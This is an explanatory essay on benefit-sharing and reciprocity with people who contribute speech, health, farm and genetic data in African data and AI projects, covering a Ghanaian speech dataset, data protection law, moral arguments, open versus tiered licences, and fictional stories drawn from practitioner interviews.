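# Reciprocity and benefit-sharing with data subjects in African data collaborations

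## Who supplies the data, who controls it, and what benefit-sharing means

Benefit-sharing means giving the people who supply data or biological samples a portion of what others gain from using them. The idea entered law through a treaty on plants, animals and microbes, then spread to the ethics of medical research. It now comes up in debates about the speech recordings, health records, DNA, farm data and face scans that people across Africa contribute to data science and artificial intelligence (AI). A university, hospital, ministry or company usually holds the data afterwards, rather than the contributors, often with money or technical help from abroad. The holder can publish the data, license them and perhaps earn money from them.

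### One speech dataset, from speaker to company

Computer scientists at the University of Ghana collected about 5,000 hours of speech in Akan, Ewe, Dagbani, Dagaare and Ikposo, five languages of Ghana and Togo (Wiafe, Abdulai and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing automatic speech recognition for low-resource ghanaian languages*). They recruited speakers through acquaintances, social media and visits to villages. Each speaker installed an Android app, accepted a consent form and described ten pictures aloud as a test. Those who passed could go on to describe up to 1,000 pictures, at 15 to 30 seconds each. The full set took four to five hours. The 6,724 speakers produced 970,148 accepted recordings, an average of 144 each, or about 48 minutes of speech. The university paid speakers by the picture through their mobile-money accounts, at a rate that Wiafe and colleagues do not report.

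Speakers lost control of their recordings almost at once. The app sent each recording to the university's server whenever the phone had a connection, and speakers could not open the files outside the app. The team collected names and phone numbers only for administration and payment, and the public files identify each speaker by a number, alongside age, gender and recording device. On the dataset's web page, *UGSpeechData*, Wiafe, Abdulai and colleagues (2023) ask users to cite eight researchers. Using numbers protects speakers from the privacy risk of a named voice, but it also keeps their names out of the credits.

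The Ghanaian work was part of WAXAL, a larger effort in which Google worked with African universities and companies to gather speech in 27 languages. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reported that the African institutions led the collection while Google's experts advised them. Siyavora and Diack (2026), announcing the release for Google in *WAXAL*, list the 5,000-hour Ghanaian corpus among the studies the initiative supported. They write that the African partners keep ownership of what they collected, and describe a shared commitment to make all of it openly available. On those terms, the university can publish the data, build on them and take the academic credit, but it has much less to sell once the same recordings are free to everyone.

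How freely the recordings can be used depends on where a user finds them. The Ghanaian laboratory's licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions, according to the copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *speech_data_ghana_ug*, an index entry for the project. Google's release is on Hugging Face, a site where developers download models and datasets, under a licence that permits both. The two releases probably share many recordings, since all eight Ghanaian researchers also co-wrote Google's technical paper and the counts of transcribed recordings nearly match in four of the five languages (18,175 and 18,020 for Ikposo, for instance). If this inference is right, a company that cannot use the laboratory's release commercially can get much the same speech from Google's.

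The companies that make speech software are at the far end of the chain. In the technical paper *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) used the transcribed speech to retrain three speech-recognition models, from Google, OpenAI and Meta. The share of words that the models got wrong fell on average by 56, 58 and 17 percent respectively. A company could sell better recognition of African languages, although these results measure usefulness and don't show that anyone has yet earned money from the Ghanaian recordings. If someone does, per-picture payment gives the speakers no share of that money, because their income from the project ended with the last picture.

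### Names for the parties

The speaker in this chain is the data subject, the person the data describe or were recorded from. A patient whose scan trains a diagnostic tool is also a data subject, as is a farmer whose yields go into a crop model. In law, the data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the term is slightly broader and also covers anyone who holds the data and can earn from them. A dataset provider assembles or publishes a dataset and chooses its licence. The Ghanaian laboratory and Google are both dataset providers, and a company that downloads a copy for its own purposes becomes a controller too.

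At a June 2025 panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025), Melissa Omino, an intellectual-property lawyer who directs a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, distinguished the language community from the data community. The language community is the people who have preserved a language and speak it, and the data community is the African developers who turn it into datasets. Their interests overlap but differ. A grant to a university laboratory benefits the data community, for example, but speakers may never notice it. Another panellist, the South African lawyer Deshni Govender, added that extraction often happens inside a country and is presented as open collaboration. The question of what data subjects should receive in return therefore also arises when the controller is local.

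### Four kinds of return

People who argue about what contributors received often confuse four things. Payment for time is a wage or fee for recording, translating or attending a clinic, and it is owed whether or not the data prove useful. Attribution is public credit, as an author, a named contributor or a named community. Reciprocity is the wider expectation that those who take data give something of value back, whether or not they profit. Benefit-sharing is narrower, because it applies only when use of the data has produced some advantage to divide, in money or in kind.

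The Ghanaian project has examples of the first and arguably the third. The mobile-money transfers paid speakers for their time. The standard phone keyboard lacked the Ewe and Ikposo alphabets, so the team designed keyboards for both languages, and speakers who can use them have received something in return even if nobody ever sells a product. Credit would mean naming the speakers who want to be named, or at least their communities. Free use of a voice assistant trained on the recordings, or a share in its revenue, would be benefit-sharing. Paying speakers well is therefore not benefit-sharing, and the complaint that "they got nothing" may be true of profits even when speakers were paid.

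Reciprocity and benefit-sharing sometimes overlap. *Rethinking benefit sharing in collaborative human genetic research from an Afrocommunitarian perspective* (Ewuoso, Sudoi and Kamuya, 2022) describes two models from medical research. Under "reasonable availability", contributors are entitled only to benefits that come directly from the use of what they gave, such as a drug developed from their samples. The "fair benefit" model lets them negotiate for other benefits, including household supplies, jobs, training and access to treatment. Other writers class many of these negotiated benefits as reciprocity.

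### From biodiversity to human genetics

The Convention on Biological Diversity, which countries began signing in 1992, made benefit-sharing an aim of international law. It recognises each state's sovereign rights over its natural resources. A company that wants to study a plant for a medicine must normally get the providing country's consent and agree on how to share the benefits of the research. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 sets out those duties in detail. Some of the longest-running schemes, including a levy on South African rooibos tea, grew from this body of law, as did the newer Cali Fund.

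Neither the convention nor the protocol covers data about people. The convention applies to genetic resources, meaning material that contains units of heredity, so it excludes voice recordings and loan histories. Human DNA contains such units, but in 1995 the convention's member countries confirmed that human genetic resources fall outside it, and the protocol has the same limit. The treaty would be a poor fit for people anyway, because it lets a government bargain over the country's plants as a natural resource, and citizens' bodies are not a natural resource of the state.

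Benefit-sharing for human samples therefore developed through research ethics, which guides researchers and funders but seldom binds them as a treaty would. According to Ewuoso and colleagues, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of geneticists, proposed in a 2000 statement that profit-making entities set aside 1 to 3 percent of research profits for projects in the communities that hosted the research. Yakubu, Mc Cartney and Sprumont (2023), in *Toward a better understanding and application of benefit sharing*, trace how the principle spread from treatments produced in clinical trials to biomedical research in general. They found few documented cases of success and more of poor practice, and they leave open whether human genetics needs its own binding treaty.

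Ewuoso and colleagues quote in full the philosopher Doris Schroeder's definition of benefit-sharing. Under this definition, people who provide human genetic resources receive "a portion of advantages/profits" from the use of those resources, to achieve justice in exchange. Schroeder adds that particular attention should go to providers who might otherwise have no reasonable access to the resulting healthcare, and that the benefits must not become an unethical inducement to take part. Applying the definition to speech or farm data means replacing "genetic resources" with "data", an analogy that needs to be justified.

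The definition draws on two ideas of justice, both of which Yakubu and colleagues find in the international consensus. Compensatory justice concerns what people are owed for what they gave or the burden they bore, while distributive justice concerns the fair division of goods across a society, whoever contributed. "Justice in exchange" is a compensatory phrase, but Schroeder's concern for people without access to healthcare is closer to distributive justice. The two ideas can favor different recipients. For example, 628 people recorded Ikposo, an endangered language, for the Ghanaian dataset. They come first on compensatory grounds, but an Ikposo speaker who recorded nothing, and who cannot read the languages in which most software works, may have as good a claim on distributive grounds. The same difficulty arises with DNA, since a sample also carries information about relatives who never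 gave one.

### What an open licence gives away

An open licence is a standard permission, given in advance, for anyone to use and share a work on a few fixed conditions or none. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, publishes the best-known set. Under CC0, the rights-holder gives up copyright and related rights as far as the law allows, so users need not pay, ask permission or name the source. Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of more than 30,000 hours of volunteers' speech, uses CC0. CC BY, the licence on Google's WAXAL release, keeps the copyright in place and mainly requires users to credit the creators whom the provider designates and indicate any changes. Those creators need not include the speakers. Both licences allow commercial use without payment, and a provider cannot withdraw either from people who already rely on it. Several newer African licences set different terms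 for different users, which is known as tiered licensing.

### What data protection law gives a data subject

A licence governs the relationship between the data provider and later users. Data subjects' own rights come mostly from data protection law, beginning with consent. Kaaniru (2025), in *Ethical AI Development in Kenya*, finds a consent requirement in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the African Union's Malabo Convention and Kenya's Data Protection Act. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, but a controller may rely on other lawful grounds instead, such as a contract or a legal duty. Data subjects can ask a controller what data it holds about them and obtain a copy. They can also ask for deletion, with exceptions, including one in the GDPR for research that deletion would seriously impair.

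These rights do not normally include a share of income. The GDPR and the Kenyan Act provide for compensation only for damage caused by unlawful handling. A controller that obtains data lawfully and profits from them owes the data subject no payment under these rules. People can refuse consent unless they are paid, but getting paid then depends on their bargaining power, and a villager with a borrowed tablet has little against a university or a technology company.

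The rights also weaken once data are shared. WAXAL participants agreed to research release under a permissive licence, which is close to broad consent, meaning agreement to unspecified future uses. A speaker may later ask the provider to delete a recording, but other people already have copies. Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, though it is debatable whether a voice can ever be anonymous, and Diack and colleagues concede that accent and language may still hint at a speaker's background. The rights also belong to individuals, while a language has no particular owner, and Kaaniru considers it largely unresolved who controls data from communal resources and who shares in the benefits.

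Because so little is settled in law, evidence of what contributors received and what has worked matters a great deal, but that evidence is very uneven. The following sections take each kind in turn, from moral argument to schemes that have run for years. A moral argument can establish that speakers deserve a share without showing that anyone withheld one. Stories assembled from interviews show what practitioners regard as typical, but they cannot prove that a named company did wrong. An investigation or court record can establish the facts of one case but gives little indication of how common such cases are. Surveys record what people want, and the text of a licence sets out what users must do. Only a pilot or a working scheme with open accounts can show whether money or anything else of value reached the people who supplied the data.

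## Arguments about what contributors are owed

Data protection law gives data subjects no share of the money made from their data, so anyone who thinks they deserve one has to argue for it on moral grounds. Some writers appeal to fair exchange, some to the duties that come with a relationship, and others to the injustice of giving very unequal parties identical terms. These arguments favour different recipients. The argument about unequal parties, for instance, mainly supports benefits for African software developers, and speakers or patients gain from it only indirectly.

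### Fair exchange

People who give something up for an enterprise should share in its gains. Contributors give up time and privacy for a dataset, so they should receive part of any gains it produces. They can also be harmed after the recording session ends. Chenai Chair, who works on African language technology, warns in the AI Now Institute's *Linguistic diversity* that surveillance may increase once states and companies can better understand how people talk in their own languages.

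*Benefit Sharing* (Schroeder, 2019) uses Robert Mayer's definition of exploitation as gaining wrongfully by failing to benefit someone as fairness requires. A controller that keeps all the gains exploits its contributors under this definition. Indonesia made a complaint of this kind in the 2000s, after it sent avian influenza samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the resulting vaccines stayed in rich countries. It stopped cooperating, and in 2011 WHO members agreed a framework under which companies and laboratories that use such samples can pay an annual contribution towards pandemic preparedness. Indonesia could bargain because it held samples that others needed, but a single speaker lacks that bargaining power because a speech project can recruit somebody else.

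Ordinary wage labour is a problem for this argument. A bricklayer bears some of the burden of building a hotel, but few people think the owner owes her a share of the room revenue after paying her wages. A defender can answer that the bricklayer knows what she is building and can price her work accordingly, while a speaker who gives broad consent cannot, because nobody has yet decided how the recordings will be used. The argument is therefore strongest for contributors who received no payment, or who agreed without knowing that a company might sell the result.

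A controller might also reply that its engineers created the value, since raw recordings are worth little until someone cleans them and trains a model. Ewuoso and colleagues answer the same objection in genetics by noting that researchers would have nothing to work on without the sample. Being necessary gives contributors some claim but doesn't determine how large it is, because electricity is just as necessary to the model. Contributors also have a much stronger claim as a group than any of them has alone. If one of the 6,724 speakers in the Ghanaian project had dropped out, the dataset would have been practically as good, but it would not exist if they all had.

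### The Afrocommunitarian argument

The argument from fair exchange supports no duty to contributors when there is no gain to share, and most samples never lead to a profitable treatment. Ewuoso and colleagues offer an argument that does not depend on profit. They draw on Afrocommunitarianism, a moral philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa centred on relationships between people. In southern Africa its core value is usually called *ubuntu*, and its best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other persons.

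On this view, people become fully human, in the moral sense, by treating others humanely. That includes returning the good others do them and meeting serious needs when they can. Research participants help researchers. Researchers who give nothing in return, or who ignore a pressing need they could ease, therefore fail morally, even if they have kept to the consent form.

Ewuoso and colleagues use the idea of friendliness to decide what counts as a benefit. Friendliness combines a sense of togetherness with action for other people's wellbeing, so a benefit is anything that helps people live well together. It could be a medically useful test result, a subsidised treatment, a scholarship or better local infrastructure. It need not come out of the study. For example, a team testing an HIV vaccine in a community that also suffers from malaria ought to provide proven malaria treatments if it has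 access to them.

Another argument appeals to partiality, the idea that duties are stronger towards people with whom one has a closer or longer relationship. Research creates such a relationship, so contributors should benefit before their relatives, and relatives before strangers. If researchers have lost touch with a contributor, the benefit should go to the nearest relatives, and if they never knew who contributed, to the community or country. Because the parties came together to advance science, that goal takes priority over improving a contributor's healthcare. Most of the duty falls on researchers, but Ewuoso and colleagues extend it to sponsors, research institutions, ethics boards and governments, and want everyone who stands to gain from the knowledge to help bear the cost.

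The argument fits a speech dataset less well than a clinical study. The University of Ghana's team has a relationship with its speakers because it recruited and paid them, but a company that downloads the recordings has none. Under partiality, the party most likely to make money therefore has the weakest duty. Ewuoso and colleagues suggest a partial remedy of tagging samples with the donor's preferences, including an agreed formula for sharing profits. They add that nobody should make commercial use of samples given to advance science without the donors' consent. The CC BY licence on Google's WAXAL release carries no such terms. However, the limit on the duty is harder for a company to invoke, because selling a voice assistant is not the advancement of science.

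A company that does not accept the philosophy may not accept the duty either. Ewuoso and colleagues acknowledge that African philosophers themselves disagree about partiality, and that similar values exist elsewhere. The existence of similar values helps their case, since the duty to return a good turn is not unique to Africa. Yakubu and colleagues add these norms to older justifications such as solidarity and justice, and still consider it an open question who should benefit, how and when.

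### Identical terms for unequal users

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) object to open licences on grounds of equality. Both are legal scholars, and they have a stake in the conclusion because they drafted the NOODL licence, which requires more of users in rich countries. Their argument relies on a South African copyright case brought by Blind SA, an organisation of blind people.

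South Africa's Copyright Act required anyone who wanted to turn a book into braille, audio or another accessible format to get the copyright owner's permission, which was often hard or impossible. Blind SA submitted evidence estimating that publishers issue only 1 to 7 percent of the world's books in formats that blind and visually impaired people can read. In September 2022 the Constitutional Court of South Africa held that the permission requirement unfairly discriminated on the ground of disability, because it treated all readers as if they were in the same position when they were not. The court added more broadly that the state must sometimes treat people differently, or more favourably, to avoid discriminating against them.

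Okorie and Omino apply this reasoning to data in four steps:

1. A rule that treats differently placed people identically is unjust if it leaves some of them at a serious disadvantage.
2. Standard open licences give every user the same permissions.
3. Users in rich countries have computing power and development tools that many African users lack, so the same permissions are worth more to them.
4. Licences for African datasets should therefore place additional or different conditions on better-resourced users.

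The analogy fails in several respects. In the copyright case, the permission requirement itself caused the shortage of books, whereas an open licence does not restrict a start-up in Nairobi, whose shortage of computing power has other causes. The court was also describing what the constitution requires of the state, and a university that chooses a licence is not making law. Finally, the constitution expressly forbids discrimination on the ground of disability but does not mention a lack of computers.

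The remedies differ too. The court lifted a restriction for disadvantaged readers and gave other readers no new duties. It did much the same in May 2025, after its temporary exception had lapsed. SECTION27 (2025), a South African public-interest law centre, reported that the judges unanimously read a replacement into the Copyright Act until a new law takes effect. Okorie and Omino, by contrast, want to add duties for the better-off. One of the court's examples, a wheelchair ramp at a clinic, helps their case more because it is an extra provision that somebody has to pay for. A condition that made a large company fund computing time for African developers would resemble the ramp, unlike one that only made the data harder for the company to use.

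A more recent judgment suggests the court may not extend this reasoning to disadvantage in general. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), a majority struck down several broad copyright exceptions for education as an arbitrary deprivation of property. Justice Majiedt dissented, stressing how much poor learners depend on access to textbooks. The majority ruled on property, not equality, so the 2022 decision stands. The majority's reasoning may even suit people who license datasets, because copyright owners choose to set tiered licences, whereas the education exceptions took control away from them.

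Rights-holders hardly need a constitutional argument to justify tiered terms. Software companies charge students less than businesses, and few people call that unjust. The Blind SA judgment supports the view that identical terms are not automatically fair, but it doesn't show that anyone who licenses an African dataset must treat users differently.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is about dataset users, who belong to what Omino calls the data community. Better terms for a developer in Accra help an Ewe speaker only if the developer builds something she can use or shares some of the proceeds with her.

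### Who reaches the market first

The equality argument is more persuasive when combined with a claim about timing. In *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) argues that an open licence gives the strongest users a first-mover advantage. Everyone gets the dataset on the same day, but a large company already has computers, engineers and other data to combine with it, so it can launch a product while a local firm is still applying for funding. By the time the local firm is ready, the large company may have taken the market. Okorie and Omino describe the same sequence.

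Testimony from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) supports this. She recalls speaking to two small organisations, Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP. According to Gebru, when Meta announced a model that it said could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told such organisations to close because they thought Meta had solved the problem. The account is second-hand and gives no figures for lost investment. It also points to a limit on what licences can do, since the investors were reacting to an announcement and would presumably have done the same whatever terms governed Meta's data.

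Speakers may well prefer a good translation tool from Meta this year to one from a local firm in five years, but the earlier tool will not necessarily be affordable. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes prices for advanced technologies as uniform across developing countries and far above local purchasing power. If so, people who recorded their voices for free or for a small fee may be unable to buy the products their recordings made possible.

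### Would open release serve contributors better?

Defenders of open licences point out that copying data doesn't use it up. If Google copies a speech dataset, a Ghanaian start-up can still use all of it. A restriction therefore prevents some uses without leaving more data for others. If speakers mostly want software that understands them, they may gain more from letting every developer try to build it than from a small share of one developer's profits.

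There is evidence that the supply of data matters. *Where Are We?* (2025) reports clear links between the availability of data in African languages and how well language models perform in them. Speech-recognition models also improved when retrained on WAXAL. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* finds that, despite a large increase in investment, the technology for African languages is still behind that for English, French or Mandarin. Experience with biodiversity law is a reason for caution about restrictions. According to Schroeder, 172 scientists from 35 countries complained in 2018 that the Convention on Biological Diversity was obstructing research meant to protect biodiversity.

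The usual reply is that customers and investors, unlike data, are limited. A local firm still has its copy of the dataset after a larger rival launches a product, but it may have no customers left. Tarkowski adds that open resources benefit everyone only if everyone has the means to use them. He rejects the charge that tiered licences close off a shared resource, because they still grant standard permissions to all and Creative Commons itself has long offered licences that forbid commercial use. He sees the requirement to contact the community first as part of the licences' purpose, because it makes the people behind the data visible to the company.

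This is a good answer to the charge that tiered licences are closed, but a less convincing one to the objection that companies may decide the contact is not worth the trouble. A company that sees millions of potential customers among Hausa speakers has good reason to negotiate. The same company could leave out Ikposo, an endangered language, because of even a modest condition. The objection is therefore strongest for small languages, whose speakers already have the least software to choose from.

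### Payment and undue inducement

Research ethicists also worry that generous returns could be an undue inducement, an offer so large that it distorts people's judgement and leads them to accept something they would otherwise refuse. The HUGO Ethics Committee's *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000) advises that benefits should not serve as an inducement to take part in genetic research, and UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics rules out "improper inducements". A related fear is that payment will crowd out altruism, make research more expensive and tempt participants to hide facts that might disqualify them.

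Ewuoso and colleagues reply that refusing to pay poor people because they are poor harms them twice, since they remain poor and also lose the money. They see the problem as an excessive offer combined with unequal power, not payment itself. They also doubt that participants are always altruistic, citing a study in which people said they had joined mainly for immediate access to good care. Their own solution is less convincing. They suggest that benefits that strengthen communal life can hardly be an undue influence, but a parent might accept a medical risk for a child's scholarship as readily as for cash.

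The danger of inducement depends on what people are asked to accept. Describing pictures aloud for a fair hourly fee carries little physical risk, although a speaker's voice can identify her. An iris scan is more serious because nobody can change an iris after a leak. Inducement became an issue in Kenya's court case over Worldcoin, which offered cryptocurrency for such scans. A share of future profits is less tempting than cash on the day because it may never arrive, which also makes it worth less to someone who needs money now.

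### Who can speak for a community

If a return goes to a community, it is often unclear who should accept it and decide how to spend it. The HUGO Ethics Committee distinguishes communities that people are born into, such as an ethnic group, from those they join or find themselves in, such as a workplace. It notes that people with a common disease may not regard themselves as a community. Languages raise similar problems. Ewe speakers live in both Ghana and Togo, so neither government represents all of them, and a chief or a university department represents even fewer.

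Traditional communities may lack the stable, representative institutions, time, money and legal advice they need to negotiate. Schroeder lists this problem among the criticisms of benefit-sharing that are solvable in principle. Tarkowski thinks a tiered licence also needs a trusted body to manage access on the community's behalf. The lack of a representative is a reason to create one, and does not entitle the controller to keep the money. But creating one is expensive, and the sums at stake may be small.

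### One dollar each, or ten thousand together

Sharing revenue among many contributors can leave each person with very little. Suppose, as an invented example, that a product earns $1 million, its maker shares 1 percent, and 10,000 people contributed the data. Each person would get $1. At 3 percent each would get $3, and even if the company gave away all its earnings, each would get only $100. Splitting the money by effort would change little. In the Ghanaian project, the average speaker made 144 recordings and the limit was 1,000, so if the average share were $1, a speaker who reached the limit would get about $7.

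The HUGO committee's proposed 1 to 3 percent applies to annual net profit, not revenue. If the $1 million in the example is revenue and a fifth of it is profit, 1 percent of that profit comes to $2,000, or 20 cents each.

The pooled $10,000 could pay for another round of recording or help to run a local service, such as a phone line that gives health advice in the language. Pooling also avoids the cost of finding and paying 10,000 people, some of whom will have died or changed their phone numbers. It suits datasets that identify speakers only by a number, and it makes undue inducement less likely, because nobody receives extra money for agreeing. The HUGO committee warns that rewarding only the participants "could create divisiveness within a group". It suggests that all members of a small group with an unusual gene could benefit, whether or not they took part.

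The committee's recommendation does not require the money to reach the contributors' own community. Its statement allows the 1 to 3 percent to go to healthcare infrastructure or humanitarian efforts in general, including international ones, although Ewuoso and colleagues describe it as funding for projects in host communities. *Genetic Benefit Sharing*, an editorial that defends the same range, cites Newfound Genomics, a Canadian company that gave 1 percent of its net profits to a charitable trust for the general population. The editorial also rejects the idea that a company fulfils its duty by paying corporate tax, which everyone owes anyway.

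Individual contributors give up a good deal for these advantages. Someone who spent four hours recording gets no more from a pooled fund than a neighbour who recorded nothing, and someone who has moved away may get nothing. This fits badly with fair exchange and with partiality, which puts the people who carried the burden first. A committee decides how to spend the money, and it may choose badly or favour its friends. A dollar paid directly to a contributor is very little, but she can spend it as she likes, and if she has a contract she can complain when it doesn't arrive. She has much less recourse if a fund builds a service she never uses.

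A project can limit these losses by paying each contributor properly at the start and pooling only the later gains. Contributors then have their money before anyone knows whether the product will sell. The HUGO committee accepts part of this arrangement. It would allow reimbursement for time, inconvenience and expenses alongside a wider distribution to the community, but it opposes any financial gain from taking part in genetic research.

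## Stories assembled from interviews with African data practitioners

The people who best know whether data contributors have gone without a fair return often have reasons to keep quiet. A researcher who criticises a funder by name may not get another grant. Two groups of scholars have dealt with this by writing fiction based on what practitioners told them. Their stories describe how data collected with good intentions can end up benefiting someone other than the contributors. Readers can easily mistake these stories for reports of real cases.

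### Ten interviews and three stories

Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues (2021), in *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*, interviewed ten African data experts who worked in universities, governments, start-ups and think tanks. They wanted to counter what they call deficit narratives, which reduce a group of people to its problems. One such narrative is that poor training and equipment cause the obstacles to data sharing in Africa.

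They transcribed the interviews, picked out recurring challenges and removed anything that might identify a person, institution or community. They based stories only on challenges that had come up in at least three interviews. Over several meetings, they built each story around two or three challenges, adding details from some interviews and leaving out details that distracted from the point. They also drew on their own experience of working with African data. The published article contains three of these "personas", invented people or organisations facing typical problems, but no quotations from the interviews.

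### The livestock company

A researcher in Wolonda, an imaginary African country, wins a two-year grant from a large foundation in the Global North. He promises to bring prosperity to livestock farmers by making mainstream markets work for them. His team collects genetic data on crops and animals, along with business data about the farms, from a cluster of villages in the south of the country. The farmers are supposed to learn whether they have the right crops and breeds, which diseases threaten them, and how their farms compare with others.

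The project has clear plans for collecting and analysing the data but no rules on storing them, reusing them or sharing them with third parties, and little information about what will happen once the grant ends. The farmers are wary of handing over their data, even to a local team that knows the region's customs, and the team finishes collecting only as the two years run out.

The team then founds a for-profit company based on the dataset to promote precision agriculture, which is farming guided by detailed data. A university in the foundation's home country stores the data because of problems with local infrastructure. The southern farmers have lost trust in the researcher, but he plans to expand across Wolonda, confident that farmers elsewhere will see the value of his predictions.

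The man who ends up with the company is local, which fits Govender's observation that extraction often happens inside a country. Abebe and colleagues do not say whether the company makes any money, what the farmers agreed to or whether they ever received the promised information, all of which affect what the farmers are owed. If the farmers learned which diseases threatened their animals, they received a return in kind, and their main complaint is that someone used the data for a purpose they had not expected. If the company never makes a profit, there is nothing to divide under the narrow definition of benefit-sharing. The story is a better argument for agreeing on later uses of the data before collection starts than for any particular share of revenue.

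### Five dollars for half an hour

DrinkUS West, an invented European non-governmental organisation (NGO), wants to bring clean water to a community in the fictional country of Buranda. It asks residents about their age, income, household, spending and water use, and pays each about $5 for a survey that takes roughly half an hour. It also takes their names, addresses and phone numbers so it can contact them again. Buranda's health ministry supplies ten years of national data on health, education and poverty. The NGO uses the two sources to work out who lacks clean water, what people could afford for it and who is most at risk of disease. It publishes the results at a leading international conference.

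Apart from a few early meetings, the residents have no say in any of this. The published findings include predictions about which places are at risk of water-related disease, and many residents of those places belong to marginalised ethnic groups. The NGO also gives government officials survey data, including details of households and their health problems, but the residents cannot access their own data nearly as easily.

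Unlike the farmers, these contributors do get something. The fee works out at $10 an hour, and the NGO assumes that better access to water is a sufficient return. Abebe and colleagues object that it assumed this on the community's behalf. They also treat the fee as a sign of unequal power, because a sum that hardly matters to the NGO is significant to respondents. Paying more would not have solved the problem, and it might have made the survey harder to refuse. Leaving out names would not have protected the residents either, because a finding about a district exposes everyone who lives there, including people who never took the survey.

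In the third story, a foreign doctoral student in "Nova Africa" wants soil samples so that she can recommend fertilisers. The farmers already have their own soil data, which they use to organise within their communities. They refuse to share it because they fear the government might claim their land, as happened to Black farmers under a former apartheid regime. In a companion case, people interviewed about gender-based violence become upset and ask to stop. The farmers' refusal suggests that some contributors would rather keep control of their data than receive a share of the proceeds, though neither case involves a failure to share benefits.

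### A corpus released under CC0

Okorie and Omino's case against identical licence terms includes two fictional stories based on conversations with data scientists, linguists, start-ups and others at conferences, workshops and work dinners between 2019 and 2024. They do not report how many people they spoke to, or how often a problem had to come up before they included it.

In the first story, Kelebogile makes educational videos in Setswana, and her laptop keeps "correcting" her words into English. At a conference, she discusses the problem with a linguist and a translator who have similar frustrations. The three of them and a data scientist who runs a start-up decide to build a corpus, or structured collection of language data, covering 20 African languages. Collaborators in five countries help label names and parts of speech, and the team needs native speakers to donate text and recordings.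 The participants contribute their own time and money, and a group of funders adds a grant.

The funders then tell them that they have released the work under CC0, so anyone can use it without payment or credit. Soon after, a global technology company uses it to build a commercial translation tool. The price is too high for local schools, community centres and the people who made the corpus. They feel betrayed, because they had shared their languages on the understanding that their communities would benefit.

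The trouble here comes from two decisions. The funders chose the terms without asking the makers, and the company set the price. A different open licence would have changed little about the price. Under CC BY, the company would have had to credit the makers but could have charged just as much. Okorie and Omino directly address how the terms were chosen when they urge funders to let grantees choose from a range of open licences.

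It is also unclear how much the corpus helped the company. Translation systems learn mainly from sentences paired with their translations, and less from labels for names and grammar. If the company could have built much the same tool without the corpus, the makers have a weaker claim to a share, although their disappointment is just as understandable.

The corpus resembles the one presented in *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022), which contains text with labelled names in 20 African languages. Together these languages have more than 500 million speakers, and the dataset's makers could include only languages for which they found volunteers. Okorie and Omino do not connect their story to this dataset, but they list the licences used by four projects of Masakhane, the African research group behind it. Three projects, including MasakhaNER, used CC BY, and the fourth used a share-alike licence. None used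 CC0, so none matches the funders' decision in the story.

### Crop photographs and two bad licences

The second story is about a project called Mkulima. Nthenya, a Kenyan data scientist, and Lungati, a computer scientist, train members of farming cooperatives to photograph their crops with a mobile app and describe them in their own language. The photographs, labelled with plant health, soil conditions and farming practices, are meant for models that predict yields and advise on fertiliser. A start-up grant pays for the first few years, after which the project has to support itself.

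When the pair look for a licence, every option has a serious drawback. A Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions would stop a large company from selling a product based on the photographs, but it would also stop local developers from improving the dataset. An open licence that requires only credit would let anyone, including the large company, build on the work. Neither licence would bring in money. Okorie and Omino compare the choice to an Igbo proverb about a poor man with two knives, one with a handle but no edge and the other with an edge but no handle.

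When the story ends, nobody has taken anything from Nthenya and Lungati. The predicted harm is that a richer firm would reach the market first, and that farmers might then be unable to afford its product or have to pay for something they helped build. Okorie and Omino add that farm datasets sometimes include land boundaries, which could help someone seize the land.

The pair also overlook a fairly common solution, in which the owner of a dataset releases it to the public for non-commercial use and sells companies separate permission. This would not be easy for two people without a lawyer, and a company might not be interested. But it could bring in some of the money the project needs, so their difficulty is partly a lack of legal help and bargaining power. Even if they sold permissions, the farmers who took the photographs would receive a share only if the project had promised them one.

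### How much the stories can prove

Fiction can be a legitimate form of argument. *Storytelling for Oppositionists and Others* (Delgado, 1989), which Abebe and colleagues cite, defends the "counterstories" that outsiders tell to unsettle what a dominant group takes for granted. The livestock story does this if it prompts a foundation to ask what will happen to farm data after a grant ends, and it only has to be plausible to have that effect. *Telling Stories Out of School* (1993), a law review article, accepts that stories can be scholarship but asks how anyone should judge whether they are valid. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that their stories "convey and conceal truths at the same time".

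The rule about three interviews reduces the risk of building a story on one person's grievance, but it applies to each challenge separately, not to the plot. Three interviewees might have complained about missing storage rules, three others about data kept abroad and three more about research that turned into a business. The livestock story could combine all of these even if no interviewee had seen them together in one project. Three interviewees might also have had the same well-known case in mind. Three in ten is a proportion of interviewees, not of projects, and Abebe and colleagues do not explain how they chose the ten.

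A story also becomes less typical with each vivid detail. *The Personas' New Clothes* (Chapman and Milham, 2006) shows this with Patrick, an imaginary small-business owner whom software designers used to represent their customers. His description included at least 21 attributes. If half the population had each attribute and the attributes were unrelated, only about 134 people in the United States would match him.

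The same arithmetic applies to the livestock story. Suppose that half of all farm-data projects had no storage rules, half met with reluctant farmers, half kept their data abroad, half led to a company and half lost the farmers' trust. If these features were unrelated, about 3 percent of projects would have all five. They are probably related, since a project without rules on reuse is more likely to turn into a company, so the true figure could be as high as 50 percent. The interviews are not enough to determine where in this range it falls.

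Chapman and Milham also complain that no evidence can refute a persona, because it is openly fictional. This is less of a problem for these stories, because the claims behind them can be tested, for example by collecting a sample of grant agreements for African farm data and counting how many have rules on storage and later use.

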